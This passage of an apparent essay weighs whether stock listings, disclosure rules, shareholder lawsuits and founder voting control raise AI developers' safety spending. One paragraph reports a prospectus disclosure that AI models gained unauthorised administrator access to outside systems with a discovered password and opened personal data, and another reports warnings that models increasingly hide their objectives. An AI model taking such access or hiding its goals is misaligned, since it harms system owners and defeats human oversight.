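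Anthropic has made one visible safety decision since then, the training delay it announced on 30 November. The delay fits his promise better than it fits the prospectus, because the company did not wait for its rivals. But managers may have decided on it before the shares began trading. They also announced it just after the company had raised more money in its listing than any other company has, when it could most easily afford a delay.

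Anthropic employees' wealth now depends heavily on the share price. NPR reported that the company's 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, though long-serving staff surely hold much more than recent recruits. A 10% fall in the price would cut the value of the average holding by over $4 million. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that these stakes could influence how staff approach safety decisions that hurt the share price. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day, so many of them can now afford to resign in protest. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell which effect is stronger.

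SpaceX has been listed for longer, but its record at xAI is even harder to interpret. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 in the six months before the listing, the second-largest drop of any developer in the index. A further fall in the next edition might only continue a decline that began while the company was private. A rise might reflect the low starting point, or managers starting to answer the survey.

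### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of listing

With so few companies, a change of ownership can alter the averages even if no developer changes its behaviour. If every developer received the same score in the next edition of the index as in July, the listed average would still rise from 1.27 to 1.40 and the private average would fall from 1.28 to 1.03, because Anthropic and xAI would now count as listed. A reader comparing the two editions might conclude that listings make developers safer.

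Comparing only Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI provides weak evidence about the effect of listing. If listing had no effect and the order were random, OpenAI would still rank as the safest one time in three. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce no more than one time in 20. To reach that standard by ranking alone, they would need at least three listed and three private developers, with every company in one group ranked above every company in the other.

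The three companies also differed long before any of them listed. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when it had to catch up with established rivals, and it now belongs to a company that earns money from rockets and satellites. If Anthropic remains more cautious than xAI, their founders' aims could explain the difference even if listing had no effect.

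Governments changed the rules in the same months. The Future of Life Institute reported that in June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, and that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Developers also updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. A late release or a stricter framework may therefore reflect government demands on listed and private companies alike.

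By 4 December, Anthropic's shares had traded on only eleven days, whereas Bernstein followed companies' inventions for five years after the companies filed to list. Cohn and colleagues found that injuries began to fall only in the second year after a change of owner. Anthropic set its current research plans, hired its safety staff and signed most of its computing contracts as a private company. Its managers will face a harder choice when sales fall short of forecasts and a finished model still needs another month of tests.

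## Can disclosure, lawsuits and shareholders raise safety spending?

Managers at a listed developer who release a model early may have to defend the decision to investors, and perhaps to a judge. Supporters of listings hope this makes managers more careful. Their best evidence comes from American mines, where injuries fell by about 13% after a new law required listed owners to include safety records in their financial reports. AI developers don't have to give investors comparable records. Shareholders can sue over misleading promises but not over weak precautions. Public shareholders at SpaceX and Anthropic also have too few votes to force a change.

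### Safety records in financial reports

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section to the Dodd-Frank financial reform law that required mine owners reporting to the SEC to list their serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. American owners also had to announce any "imminent danger order" within four business days. The mine regulator already published this information on its website, usually within a day of an inspection, so the law revealed almost nothing new. It did put the information where investors would see it.

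*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't, before and after the law. An earlier draft, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), covers 151 owners that had to report. At their mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the other mines. Coal miners at these mines also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue, so owners seem to have given up some profit for safety.

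Investors' reactions may explain why. Companies' shares fell by an average of 0.41% around the announcement of an imminent danger order, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reported that funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company announced an order to investors as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website.

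The reporting rule is a likelier cause than public anger about the disaster, which might have pushed large, well-known owners to improve anyway. After similar accidents in 2006, Congress passed a safety law that applied to every mine, and the two groups responded alike.

Gilje and Wittry found that coal mines became more dangerous under listed ownership. The two studies are compatible if listed owners face extra pressure to cut costs and a reporting rule offsets some of that pressure.

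Safety records for AI developers are not as uniform as mine inspectors' citations, though some states are starting to require incident reports. From January 2027, New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). Both laws apply whether or not a developer is listed. The mine study suggests that repeating such reports in financial filings could improve safety even when the facts are already public. But the SEC has declined to adopt disclosure rules specific to AI.

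### What developers tell investors

Without such a rule, developers mostly decide for themselves which risks matter enough to investors to disclose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, still expects a listing to bring out much more information (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). He argues that many people will question a listed company, and that it will answer partly because securities law requires it and partly because it wants investors' trust. He thinks this incentive could be as powerful as the rest of Anthropic's governance structure.

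Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

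Anthropic also told investors that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine this work. According to Nolan, it warned that models have become better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic gave more than 90 pages of its filing to risks of all kinds, while SpaceX gave 38, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

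But a longer warning can be less frank. A few weeks before the filing, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to The State of AI, he put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

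Other companies' filings show a larger gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched AI incidents to the filings of the companies that supplied or used the systems. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or the news.

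In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to the company's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk in the first incident but not the harm in the second. Securities law lets a company leave out harm that costs its shareholders nothing, so disclosure can help with short-termism but does little about harm to others.

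Companies also rarely updated their risk warnings to reflect an incident, doing so for only about 1% of them. Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents and filings, though human checks largely agreed with the classifications. The incidents come largely from news reports, so the results offer little evidence about catastrophes that haven't happened, which Anthropic did warn about.

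### Suing over a safety promise

Shareholders can sue a company for misleading them, but not simply for selling something dangerous. The easiest case is over the prospectus, because the Securities Act of 1933 covers even honest mistakes there. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offering price, so buyers of Anthropic's shares would generally recover nothing while the shares traded above $83.

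Shareholders who sue over a speech, blog post or later report usually rely on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. They must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Investors often sue under both laws, as they did over a data centre project described by The D&O Diary (2026).

A lawsuit against General Motors shows how investors can use regulatory disclosures in court after an accident. In October 2023, a driverless car from its subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it was required to tell regulators what had happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let their main claims proceed. The judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record, and Pao and colleagues expect courts to compare AI developers'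 statements with incident reports in the same way.

The judge also ruled that investors could sue over Cruise's description of its cars as having "Level 4" autonomy, because engineers have a published definition of that term, but not over "fully driverless", which investors would have understood to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel. Pao and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, advised companies to use plain, non-technical language and to watch for words like "all" and "every". They noted that general statements about safety often count as puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

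Companies that follow this advice will make fewer false promises but may also make fewer useful ones. The statements below are invented, though the second resembles one made by Anthropic and the third resembles one made by OpenAI.

| Statement | Could investors sue if it proved misleading? |
|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously." | Probably not, because it is too vague |
| "We may move more slowly to make our systems safer." | Probably not, because it promises nothing |
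| "We will give safety research 20% of our computing power." | Perhaps, if the company knew it would not do so |
| "Outside experts test every model before our staff use it." | Yes, if company records show otherwise |

*Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) says that the founders' letter in Anthropic's prospectus kept the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if the company lost ground to competitors. A shareholder could hardly sue the founders for not using that option. But the letter makes it legally safer for managers to delay a model, because investors can't easily claim that nobody warned them.

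A 1995 law protects listed companies' forecasts and plans. Shareholders generally can't win damages over one if the company labelled it as a statement about the future and added specific warnings, or if they can't prove that the company knew it was false. The law does not protect statements made in connection with an initial public offering, though judges may still excuse a forecast that came with clear warnings. A safety pledge is therefore riskier in a company's first prospectus than in the next year's annual report.

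OpenAI's broken promise to give a safety team 20% of its computing power shows another limit of lawsuits. If the company had been listed when it made the promise, investors would have had to prove that it never intended to keep its word, or that it later misled them about its progress. They would also have had to show a loss, but the shares might well have risen if OpenAI moved chips from safety research to popular products. Lawsuits are therefore more likely after an accident than after a quiet cut to safety work.

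Most of the recent AI lawsuits concern matters other than safety spending. Cooley (2026) sorted the 2025 lawsuits into claims that companies exaggerated what their AI could do, claims that products did not work as advertised, and ordinary fraud claims involving AI. Some cases are more closely related to safety spending. According to DLA Piper (2025), investors accused the data company Innodata of having only eight employees to develop AI and of not raising its research spending. A developer that exaggerated the size of its safety team could face a similar claim.

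Plaintiffs can also use a company's own statements against it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers strengthen negligence claims against themselves when they acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards. In November 2026, four non-profits asked a California court to freeze the most advanced AI development at five companies. They quoted executives' own warnings, and no court has ruled (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). One defendant, OpenAI, is not listed, so a developer can face such a lawsuit without a stock market listing.

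The threat of shareholder lawsuits may also weaken. For decades, the SEC discouraged companies from listing if their rules forced shareholders into private arbitration, but it dropped its objection in September 2025. In arbitration, shareholders usually bring claims one at a time, and the public may never see the evidence. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, changed its company law in 2025, and the change seems to preserve shareholders' access to a court. It does not apply to SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas.

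### Employees who report problems

Employees often learn of a broken safety promise before investors do, and a listing gives them more legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. Most employees of private companies lack this protection.

The SEC can also pay people 10% to 30% of the money from penalties if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. This applies to private companies too. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's staff agreements discouraged people from contacting regulators.

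Sarbanes-Oxley clearly protects an engineer who reports that managers misled investors about a model's tests, but it may not protect one who reports only that the model is dangerous. Vague safety promises also make it harder for a company's employees to argue that anyone misled investors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap by protecting certain safety staff at frontier developers when they report a catastrophic danger. It covers both listed and private developers, so a listing adds less protection in California than elsewhere.

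### What large investors want

Large shareholders can make it easier for managers to make risky investments with slow returns. *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales, 2013) studied American companies partly owned by institutions. Companies with ten percentage points more institutional ownership produced about 7% more patents, weighted by citations, for the same research spending. To test whether institutions caused the difference, the economists used companies' entry into the S&P 500, which leads many funds to buy their shares.

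The economists suggest that institutions watch managers closely enough to tell bad luck from bad management. Chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after profits fell when institutions owned more of the company. A manager who delays a model for safety similarly needs investors to understand why. But investors can learn to judge research that leads to products more easily than research that prevents rare disasters. The economists also found no such link for institutions that spread their money very widely, as index funds do.

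Index funds might have a different reason to support safety, because they own shares in many of the companies that an AI accident could damage. The six-week delay described earlier costs the developer $1.5 billion, saves it an expected $0.5 billion and saves outsiders $5 billion. If a fund owned 7% of the developer and 7% of every other listed company, its investors would gain from the delay as long as listed companies would otherwise bear more than a fifth of the outsiders' losses. A cyberattack that closed banks and factories might meet that condition, but damage to elections might not.

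That calculation is too favourable, because the fund also owns chipmakers, cloud companies and businesses that use AI, and some of them would lose from the delay. The fund's manager also has little to gain. If half of the outsiders' losses fell on listed companies, the delay would be worth $105 million to the fund's investors. At a fee of 0.03% a year, the manager would earn an extra $31,500 a year, barely enough to pay one expert to study the question.

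The evidence on how such funds behave is mixed. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2021) found that companies' emissions tended to fall when BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned more of their shares. But in the year to June 2024, Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies, and BlackRock supported about 4% of those it considered worldwide.

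Pressing for restraint is also legally risky. In 2024, Texas and other states sued the three firms, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal output. A fund that asked every AI developer to slow down could face a similar accusation.

### What shareholders can vote on

Shareholders can put their own proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, but boards can usually ignore the result. Proposals about AI have mostly asked for reports or more oversight, not for a delay to a model. In 2024, proposals that Alphabet and Meta report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation each won roughly a sixth of the vote. A proposal for a board committee on AI at Amazon won about a tenth, and a proposal that Microsoft report on how it obtains training data won more than a third.

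The vote totals at Alphabet and Meta don't show how many outside shareholders supported the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes, and Alphabet's founders had about 51% of Alphabet's. If they all voted against the proposal, more than two-fifths of the other votes at Meta and about a third at Alphabet were for it. The true proportions were probably higher, since some outside shareholders don't vote.

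Under the SEC's rule, shareholders can submit a proposal only if they have held at least $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Somebody who first bought Anthropic's shares at the listing therefore can't submit one before November 2027. Texas law lets listed companies based there require a holding of at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the total.

Companies can also leave out shareholder proposals about their "ordinary business", which might include the timing of a product release. The SEC's staff used to review most such decisions. For the season that ended in September 2026, the staff stopped doing so in most cases, which left companies freer to exclude proposals on their own judgement.

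Even a successful shareholder proposal would have little force at the newly listed developers. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes. Sulaeman (2026) argued in *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision* that the company's public shareholders have very limited power over decisions about climate, water or regulatory risks. Shareholders can still sell their shares, but mine owners' share prices fell because investors could see a specific safety failure, and shareholders in an AI developer usually can't see one.

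### Where the money goes

A listing also raises money, which should make safety easier to afford, but a lack of cash probably wasn't what limited Anthropic's safety work. The $131 billion it held before the listing could have funded a 300-person research group for more than 400 years, at $1 million per person per year.

Computing power is harder to get than cash. A company can buy more chips with new money, but its managers still have to divide them among serving customers, developing new models and doing safety research. Ortutay reported that Anthropic warned investors it could fall behind competitors if it did not "direct our compute effectively across our workloads".

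A bigger safety budget may not make a developer's models safer. Suppose a developer gives safety research 5% of its computing power and keeps that share when its total computing power doubles after listing. Safety research gets twice as much computing power, but so does everything else, including the work on more capable models. Anthropic warned that capabilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

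The extra cash makes a delay easier to survive, as long as the company doesn't commit it to larger computing contracts. According to Mills, Anthropic warned that missing certain payments could trigger defaults on its other agreements.

Some of the wealth created by the listing could pay for safety research outside Anthropic. The company's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund also holds 6.5% of the company's stock, according to Vonk. That stake would be worth about $97 billion, based on a press estimate of the company's value at the offering price. If the fund spent 5% of its stake each year and gave a fifth of that to safety research, researchers would receive nearly $1 billion a year. But this funding would depend on Anthropic's share price, and the researchers would have no power to delay the company's models.

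## Does extra voting power for founders protect long-term spending?

Extra votes let a founder continue a long-term project that other shareholders want to cancel. Companies whose insiders have such votes tend to patent more than similar companies, but their gain in market value fades as they age, and some controlling shareholders spend company money badly. A founder whom nobody can dismiss can pay for safety precautions over investors' objections or refuse to pay for them.

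### How a tenth of the shares can outvote the rest

Founders usually get extra votes through dual-class shares. The public buys shares with one vote each, while the founder holds shares that carry more votes, often ten, and the same claim on profits. Suppose a founder owns ten of a company's 100 shares, and each of hers carries ten votes. She has 100 votes and the other shareholders have 90, so she holds 52.6% of the votes with 10% of the shares.

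If each of her shares carries *k* votes, she has a majority once she owns more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the company. With ten votes a share, that is one-eleventh, or about 9.1%. The founder in the example is just above this threshold. If the company sold ten new ordinary shares to raise money, she and the other shareholders would have 100 votes each, and she would lose her majority.

An AI developer that keeps issuing shares to raise money could weaken its founders' control. Elon Musk's share of the vote at SpaceX could fall a long way and still be a majority. He has more than 80% of the votes and about 42% of the economic rights, according to Adams and Ferreira (2026) in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*. Anthropic's founders have a fixed 50.1% of the vote that new shares cannot dilute, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg,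 Elon Musk*.

A founder with most of the votes doesn't have to fear a hostile bidder or an activist fund, which removes one of the pressures in Stein's model. But she may still care about today's share price, for instance because her staff might leave if their shares lose value.

### How common dual-class listings are, and how they perform

In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) counted 37 dual-class companies among the 90 operating companies that listed in the United States in 2025, or 41.1%, up from 6.6% in 2000. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 were dual-class. Almost all of the largest technology companies choose this structure. Adams and Ferreira found that dual-class companies made up close to 95% of the market value of technology listings in 2025.

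Ritter also measured how shares performed over the three years after their first day of trading and compared them with shares in companies of similar size and valuation.

| Companies that listed in 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Difference from similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, one class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
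| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, one class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* found the opposite. The median company with several share classes trailed the American market by about 22 percentage points a year, while the median company with one class trailed it by about 16. Both results could be right, because Ritter reported averages, which a few enormous successes can pull up, and MSCI reported medians, which reflect the typical company. MSCI also followed each company from its listing to the end of 2025, while Ritter followed companies for three years.

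Neither comparison shows that extra votes make a company perform better or worse. Founders can demand more control when investors are eager to buy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) reported that founders were more likely to have control at younger companies with more valuable patents. Such companies might have performed just as well with one vote per share.

### Evidence that control protects research

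*Growth opportunities, short-term market pressure, and dual-class share structure* (Jordan, Kim and Liu, 2016) compared dual-class companies with similar single-class companies. The dual-class companies had fewer short-term institutional investors, fewer analysts following them and a lower chance of being taken over. Their sales grew faster, and they did more research relative to their size.

When companies merged their share classes into one, short-term pressure rose and growth opportunities declined. The decline in opportunities may have come first, since a founder whose company has run out of good projects has less reason to keep control. Having fewer stock analysts covering a company can also do harm, because companies that lost coverage released more toxic chemicals.

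Baran, Forst and Via (2023), in *Dual-class share structure and innovation*, found that companies produced more and better patents the further insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the profits. They compared dual-class companies with single-class ones that had similar protection against takeovers. The benefit appeared mainly at companies that were short of money or faced strong competition, and it faded within ten years of listing. It also depended on having innovative insiders.

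Founders might demand extra votes just when they have promising inventions on the way. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation* (2018), the three economists said they therefore matched companies partly on the patents they had pending when they listed. This accounts for inventions that companies had already filed patents for, but not for ideas only the founder knew about.

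*Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?* (Chemmanur and Tian, 2018) came closer to an experiment. It used shareholder votes on whether to remove takeover defences, such as rules that let shareholders replace only some of the directors each year. A company where 51% vote for removal should be much like one where 49% do, so a later difference in patents probably comes from the result of the vote.

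Chemmanur and Tian examined 233 votes that fell within ten percentage points of the 50% threshold. In the year after the vote, companies where the proposal passed had about 47% fewer patents than companies where it failed. Their patents from the second and third years also received about 15% fewer citations each.

However, a company where 41% of shareholders want to remove a defence may differ a lot from one where 59% do. When Chemmanur and Tian kept only the 58 votes within two points of the threshold, the effect was no longer statistically significant, though a sample that small could easily miss a real effect. The votes were also only advisory, so some boards presumably kept their defences after losing. That makes such a large fall in patents surprising.

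*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) tracks companies that changed their voting structure between 1971 and 2022. About 230 adopted dual-class shares after listing, and about 350 gave them up. Patent output rose after companies adopted the structure and stayed higher than at companies that kept one class. It fell and stayed lower after companies gave the structure up. Companies that switched had followed similar trends beforehand to those that did not, so they were probably not already becoming more or less innovative.

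Kim and colleagues attribute the result to the founder's fear of dismissal. Much of a founder's work is useful only to her own company. Once she has done it, shareholders can replace her and keep the benefit, so she puts in less effort unless her position is secure. The evidence may be dated, though. Since 1994, American exchanges have not let a listed company reduce its existing shareholders' votes, so most of the 230 companies probably adopted dual-class shares before then.

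### Evidence that controllers misuse their power

A founder who owns 10% of a company bears only ten cents of each dollar it wastes. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, tested whether such founders and other insiders take advantage of this. In their largest sample, of 503 dual-class companies, insiders held an average of 67% of the votes but 39% of the claim on profits.

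The larger the insiders' share of the votes was relative to their economic stake, the less outside shareholders valued each dollar of the company's cash. Companies with a larger gap also paid their chief executives more, made worse acquisitions, and created less shareholder wealth from spending on buildings and equipment. The result about cash is worrying for AI developers because they hold large amounts of it.

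Masulis and colleagues could not show that extra votes caused these problems. Adams and Ferreira add that the ratio of insiders' votes to their economic stake rises either when they gain votes or when they own less of the company. The problems may therefore come from insiders having little of their own money at risk, regardless of how many votes they have.

Managers with secure jobs may also become lazy. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan studied individual plants after American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. Companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. Managers seemed more interested in avoiding difficult decisions than in expanding their companies.

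*Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* found that state anti-takeover laws hurt companies' performance only where competition was weak. Frontier AI developers have strong rivals, so competition should keep their founders working hard even if shareholders can't dismiss them. That isn't entirely good for safety, because a founder who wanted an easier life might release new models less often.

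Economists also disagree about how the state laws affected innovation. Chemmanur and Tian cite Atanassov (2013), who found that the laws reduced it. *Corporate Governance and Innovation* (Sapra, Subramanian and Subramanian, 2014) found more innovation where takeovers were easy or where the law effectively stopped them, and less in between. A founder with most of the votes has nearly complete protection from takeovers, so this result suggests that founder control may encourage innovation.

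All of these studies share a weakness. According to Chemmanur and Tian, Karpoff and Wittry (2015) showed that many of the laws did not make takeovers harder for the companies they covered. Simply comparing companies before and after a law may therefore mislead.

Extra votes seem to do more to prevent a company's sale than to prevent its chief executive's replacement. In *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) found that chief executives stayed for a median of 5.6 years after listing at dual-class companies and 4.4 years at similar companies with one class of shares. The difference arose because buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies but only 16% of the dual-class ones. Apart from acquisitions, chief executives left both groups at similar rates, about 7% to 8% a year. The study included only 79 dual-class companies, so it could have missed a modest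 difference.

Protection against a sale could matter a great deal for safety, since a buyer might cancel precautions that the founder supported. But if founders often step down within a few years, a developer's safety spending will also depend on their successors and on whether the founders keep their votes after leaving.

### Benefits that fade with age

Investors value founder control most when a company is young. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) that matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class companies that listed at about the same time. It compared their Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the listing year, the average was 3.20 for dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of 14%. The premium lasted through the sixth year. From the seventh year, dual-class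 companies had a q about 0.2 lower than the others.

Over the first eight years, insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34% of the shares, while the gap between their votes and their ownership widened from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount appeared mainly at companies where this gap had grown. But some companies may have had both a high price and founder-friendly terms because investors were excited about them at the start. The premium could then have faded as that excitement wore off.

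Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern at companies that switched to dual-class shares after listing. Tobin's q rose by 0.21 in the year of the switch, and the gain had disappeared ten years later, but patent output remained higher. A dual-class company can therefore lose its extra market value while still doing more long-term research. The value may fade because the founder takes more for herself over time. A low share price would thus not show that a founder had stopped protecting safety spending.

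### Should founder control expire?

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel argued that founders should not have control for life, even if they are the best leaders when their companies list, because technology changes, founders age, and heirs may inherit the votes. A founder can also sell most of her shares while keeping control, so she bears less and less of the financial cost of her mistakes.

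A founder with extra votes is unlikely to give up control voluntarily. Suppose she owns 5% of a company, and ending her extra votes would raise its value by $10 billion. Her shares would gain $500 million, so she would refuse if she valued control at more than that.

Defenders of founder control reply that investors often can't judge a founder's plan until she has carried it out. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Chemmanur and Jiao (2012) in which a founder chooses between a project that shows quick results and a more valuable one that looks worse at first. With one vote per share, she could lose control of the company if early results are poor, so she is tempted to choose the quick project. Extra votes remove this temptation, but they also let an untalented founder neglect her work, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a founder is talented.

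A sunset clause is a compromise that eventually ends the founder's extra votes. A time-based clause might end them seven years after the listing unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. An event-based clause ends them when the founder dies, leaves the company or sells too many of her shares. The valuation study by Cremers and colleagues supports time-based clauses that take effect no earlier than the seventh year.

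Many existing sunset clauses do little to limit a founder who wants to stay in control. According to Adams and Ferreira, an earlier version of Kim and colleagues' research found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had such a clause. Most of these clauses took effect when the founder transferred shares or owned too few, which she can usually avoid.

Kim and colleagues warn that sunset clauses may have a downside. When companies without such a clause gave up dual-class shares, their value fell for a time, but companies with a clause saw no clear change. Kim and colleagues suggest that founders who expected to lose control had been putting in less effort all along, so less was lost when their control ended. A simpler possibility is that investors knew in advance when a founder's control would end, and the share price adjusted years earlier.

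A time-based clause would also affect safety decisions before it took effect. A founder with a year of control left would have to consider how shareholders will judge her once they can dismiss her, so she might refuse a delay she would have accepted earlier. But the clause would also let shareholders remove a reckless founder. An event-based clause has no deadline, though a careful founder's control could end suddenly if she died. If the clause depended on how many shares she owned, she could also lose control by giving them to charity.

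### Votes that grow with time

Companies can also give extra votes to anyone who holds shares for long enough. This is called tenure voting, and its supporters hope it rewards patient investors as well as founders.

In 2014, France passed the Florange Act, which gave shares in listed companies double votes by default if they had been registered to the same owner for at least two years. Companies could opt out with two-thirds of the votes at a shareholder meeting, and many did. At those companies, most investors evidently did not want extra votes for holding their shares longer, or did not want other shareholders to have them.

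The law was meant to encourage long-term ownership, but the government itself used it to increase its influence over the carmaker Renault. The government owned about 15% of Renault, whose board wanted to opt out of the law and keep one vote a share. In April 2015, the government temporarily bought almost 5% more and blocked the opt-out. Double votes would let it sell shares later and keep much of its influence with less money at stake.

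Tenure voting protects a founder less than dual-class shares do. Suppose she owns 20 of a company's 100 shares and has held them long enough to get double votes. If everyone else bought recently, she has 40 of the 120 votes, or 33%. If half of the other shares also qualify, she has 40 of 160, or 25%. Once every share qualifies, she is back to 20%. Her extra power shrinks as other shareholders hold their shares for longer, when she also needs less protection from short-term investors.

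### Which safety spending founder control protects

Voting control can reduce short-termism, but it doesn't make a company pay for harm to outsiders. In the earlier example of a six-week delay, patient shareholders would gain from the version that costs the developer $0.3 billion but lose from the one that costs $1.5 billion.

| Who decides | Delay that costs $0.3 billion | Delay that costs $1.5 billion |
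|---|---|---|
| A manager who fears dismissal and cares only about money | May refuse, in case investors mistake the delay for weak sales | Refuses |
| A controlling founder who cares only about long-run profit | Accepts | Refuses |
| A controlling founder who also cares enough about outsiders | Accepts | Accepts |

Extra votes let a founder keep control while owning less of the company, so she bears less of the cost if she chooses to protect outsiders. The more expensive delay costs shareholders a net $1 billion. If she owns 10% of the company, she loses $100 million and the other shareholders lose $900 million, whether they agree or not. The same gap between votes and ownership lets a controller waste money mostly at other shareholders' expense. In an ordinary company, though, shareholders might sue if she openly put outsiders ahead of them, as eBay did at Craigslist.

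Founder control also takes power away from large index funds. These funds have a reason to want more caution because they also hold shares in other companies, but they have rarely acted on it. A founder whose wealth is mostly in her own company has much less reason to worry about damage to other businesses. *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* (Shill, 2023) discusses these wider effects and includes a social media company among its hypothetical examples.

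### Meta as a test

Mark Zuckerberg has used his majority of Meta's votes to protect long-term spending. In 2022, Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value while the company was investing heavily in virtual reality. The division, Reality Labs, made an operating loss of $13.7 billion that year. Kim and colleagues note that investors blamed the dual-class shares for Meta's poor performance. At a company with one vote per share, an activist fund might have tried to replace the board, but nobody could outvote Zuckerberg.

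Zuckerberg did respond to some of the pressure. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and more the following year. But he kept funding the virtual reality project, and Reality Labs lost another $16.1 billion in 2023. His votes let him choose which spending to protect, including spending on a project that investors had good reason to doubt.

Zuckerberg could have used the same power to protect Meta's users at the expense of its advertising revenue. In a 2023 lawsuit, Massachusetts alleged that he had personally rejected a proposal to disable Instagram filters that imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery, despite colleagues' warnings that the filters could harm young people. Meta disputed the state's account and said that it banned filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery. If the allegation is true, short-term investors did not force him to reject the proposal, because they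 could not have removed him for accepting it.

A social media company without founder control may be no safer. Twitter had one class of shares, and in 2022 its board agreed to sell the company to Musk for $44 billion. Australia's online safety regulator later reported that Twitter, by then renamed X, had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% after the sale. A founder with voting control could have blocked the sale, but only one who opposed it would have done so.

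Among AI developers, founder control has not coincided with high safety ratings. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta, and Meta scored higher than xAI. Founders hold about 51% of the votes at Alphabet, 61% at Meta and more than 80% at SpaceX, which owns xAI. With only three companies, scores would fall in exactly the reverse order of founder control one time in six by chance. Still, Meta's D+ is hard to blame on impatient shareholders, because Zuckerberg kept Reality Labs going through $30 billion of losses in two years and could have paid for much more safety work if he had wanted it.

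## Do public-benefit charters and controlling foundations hold once shares trade?

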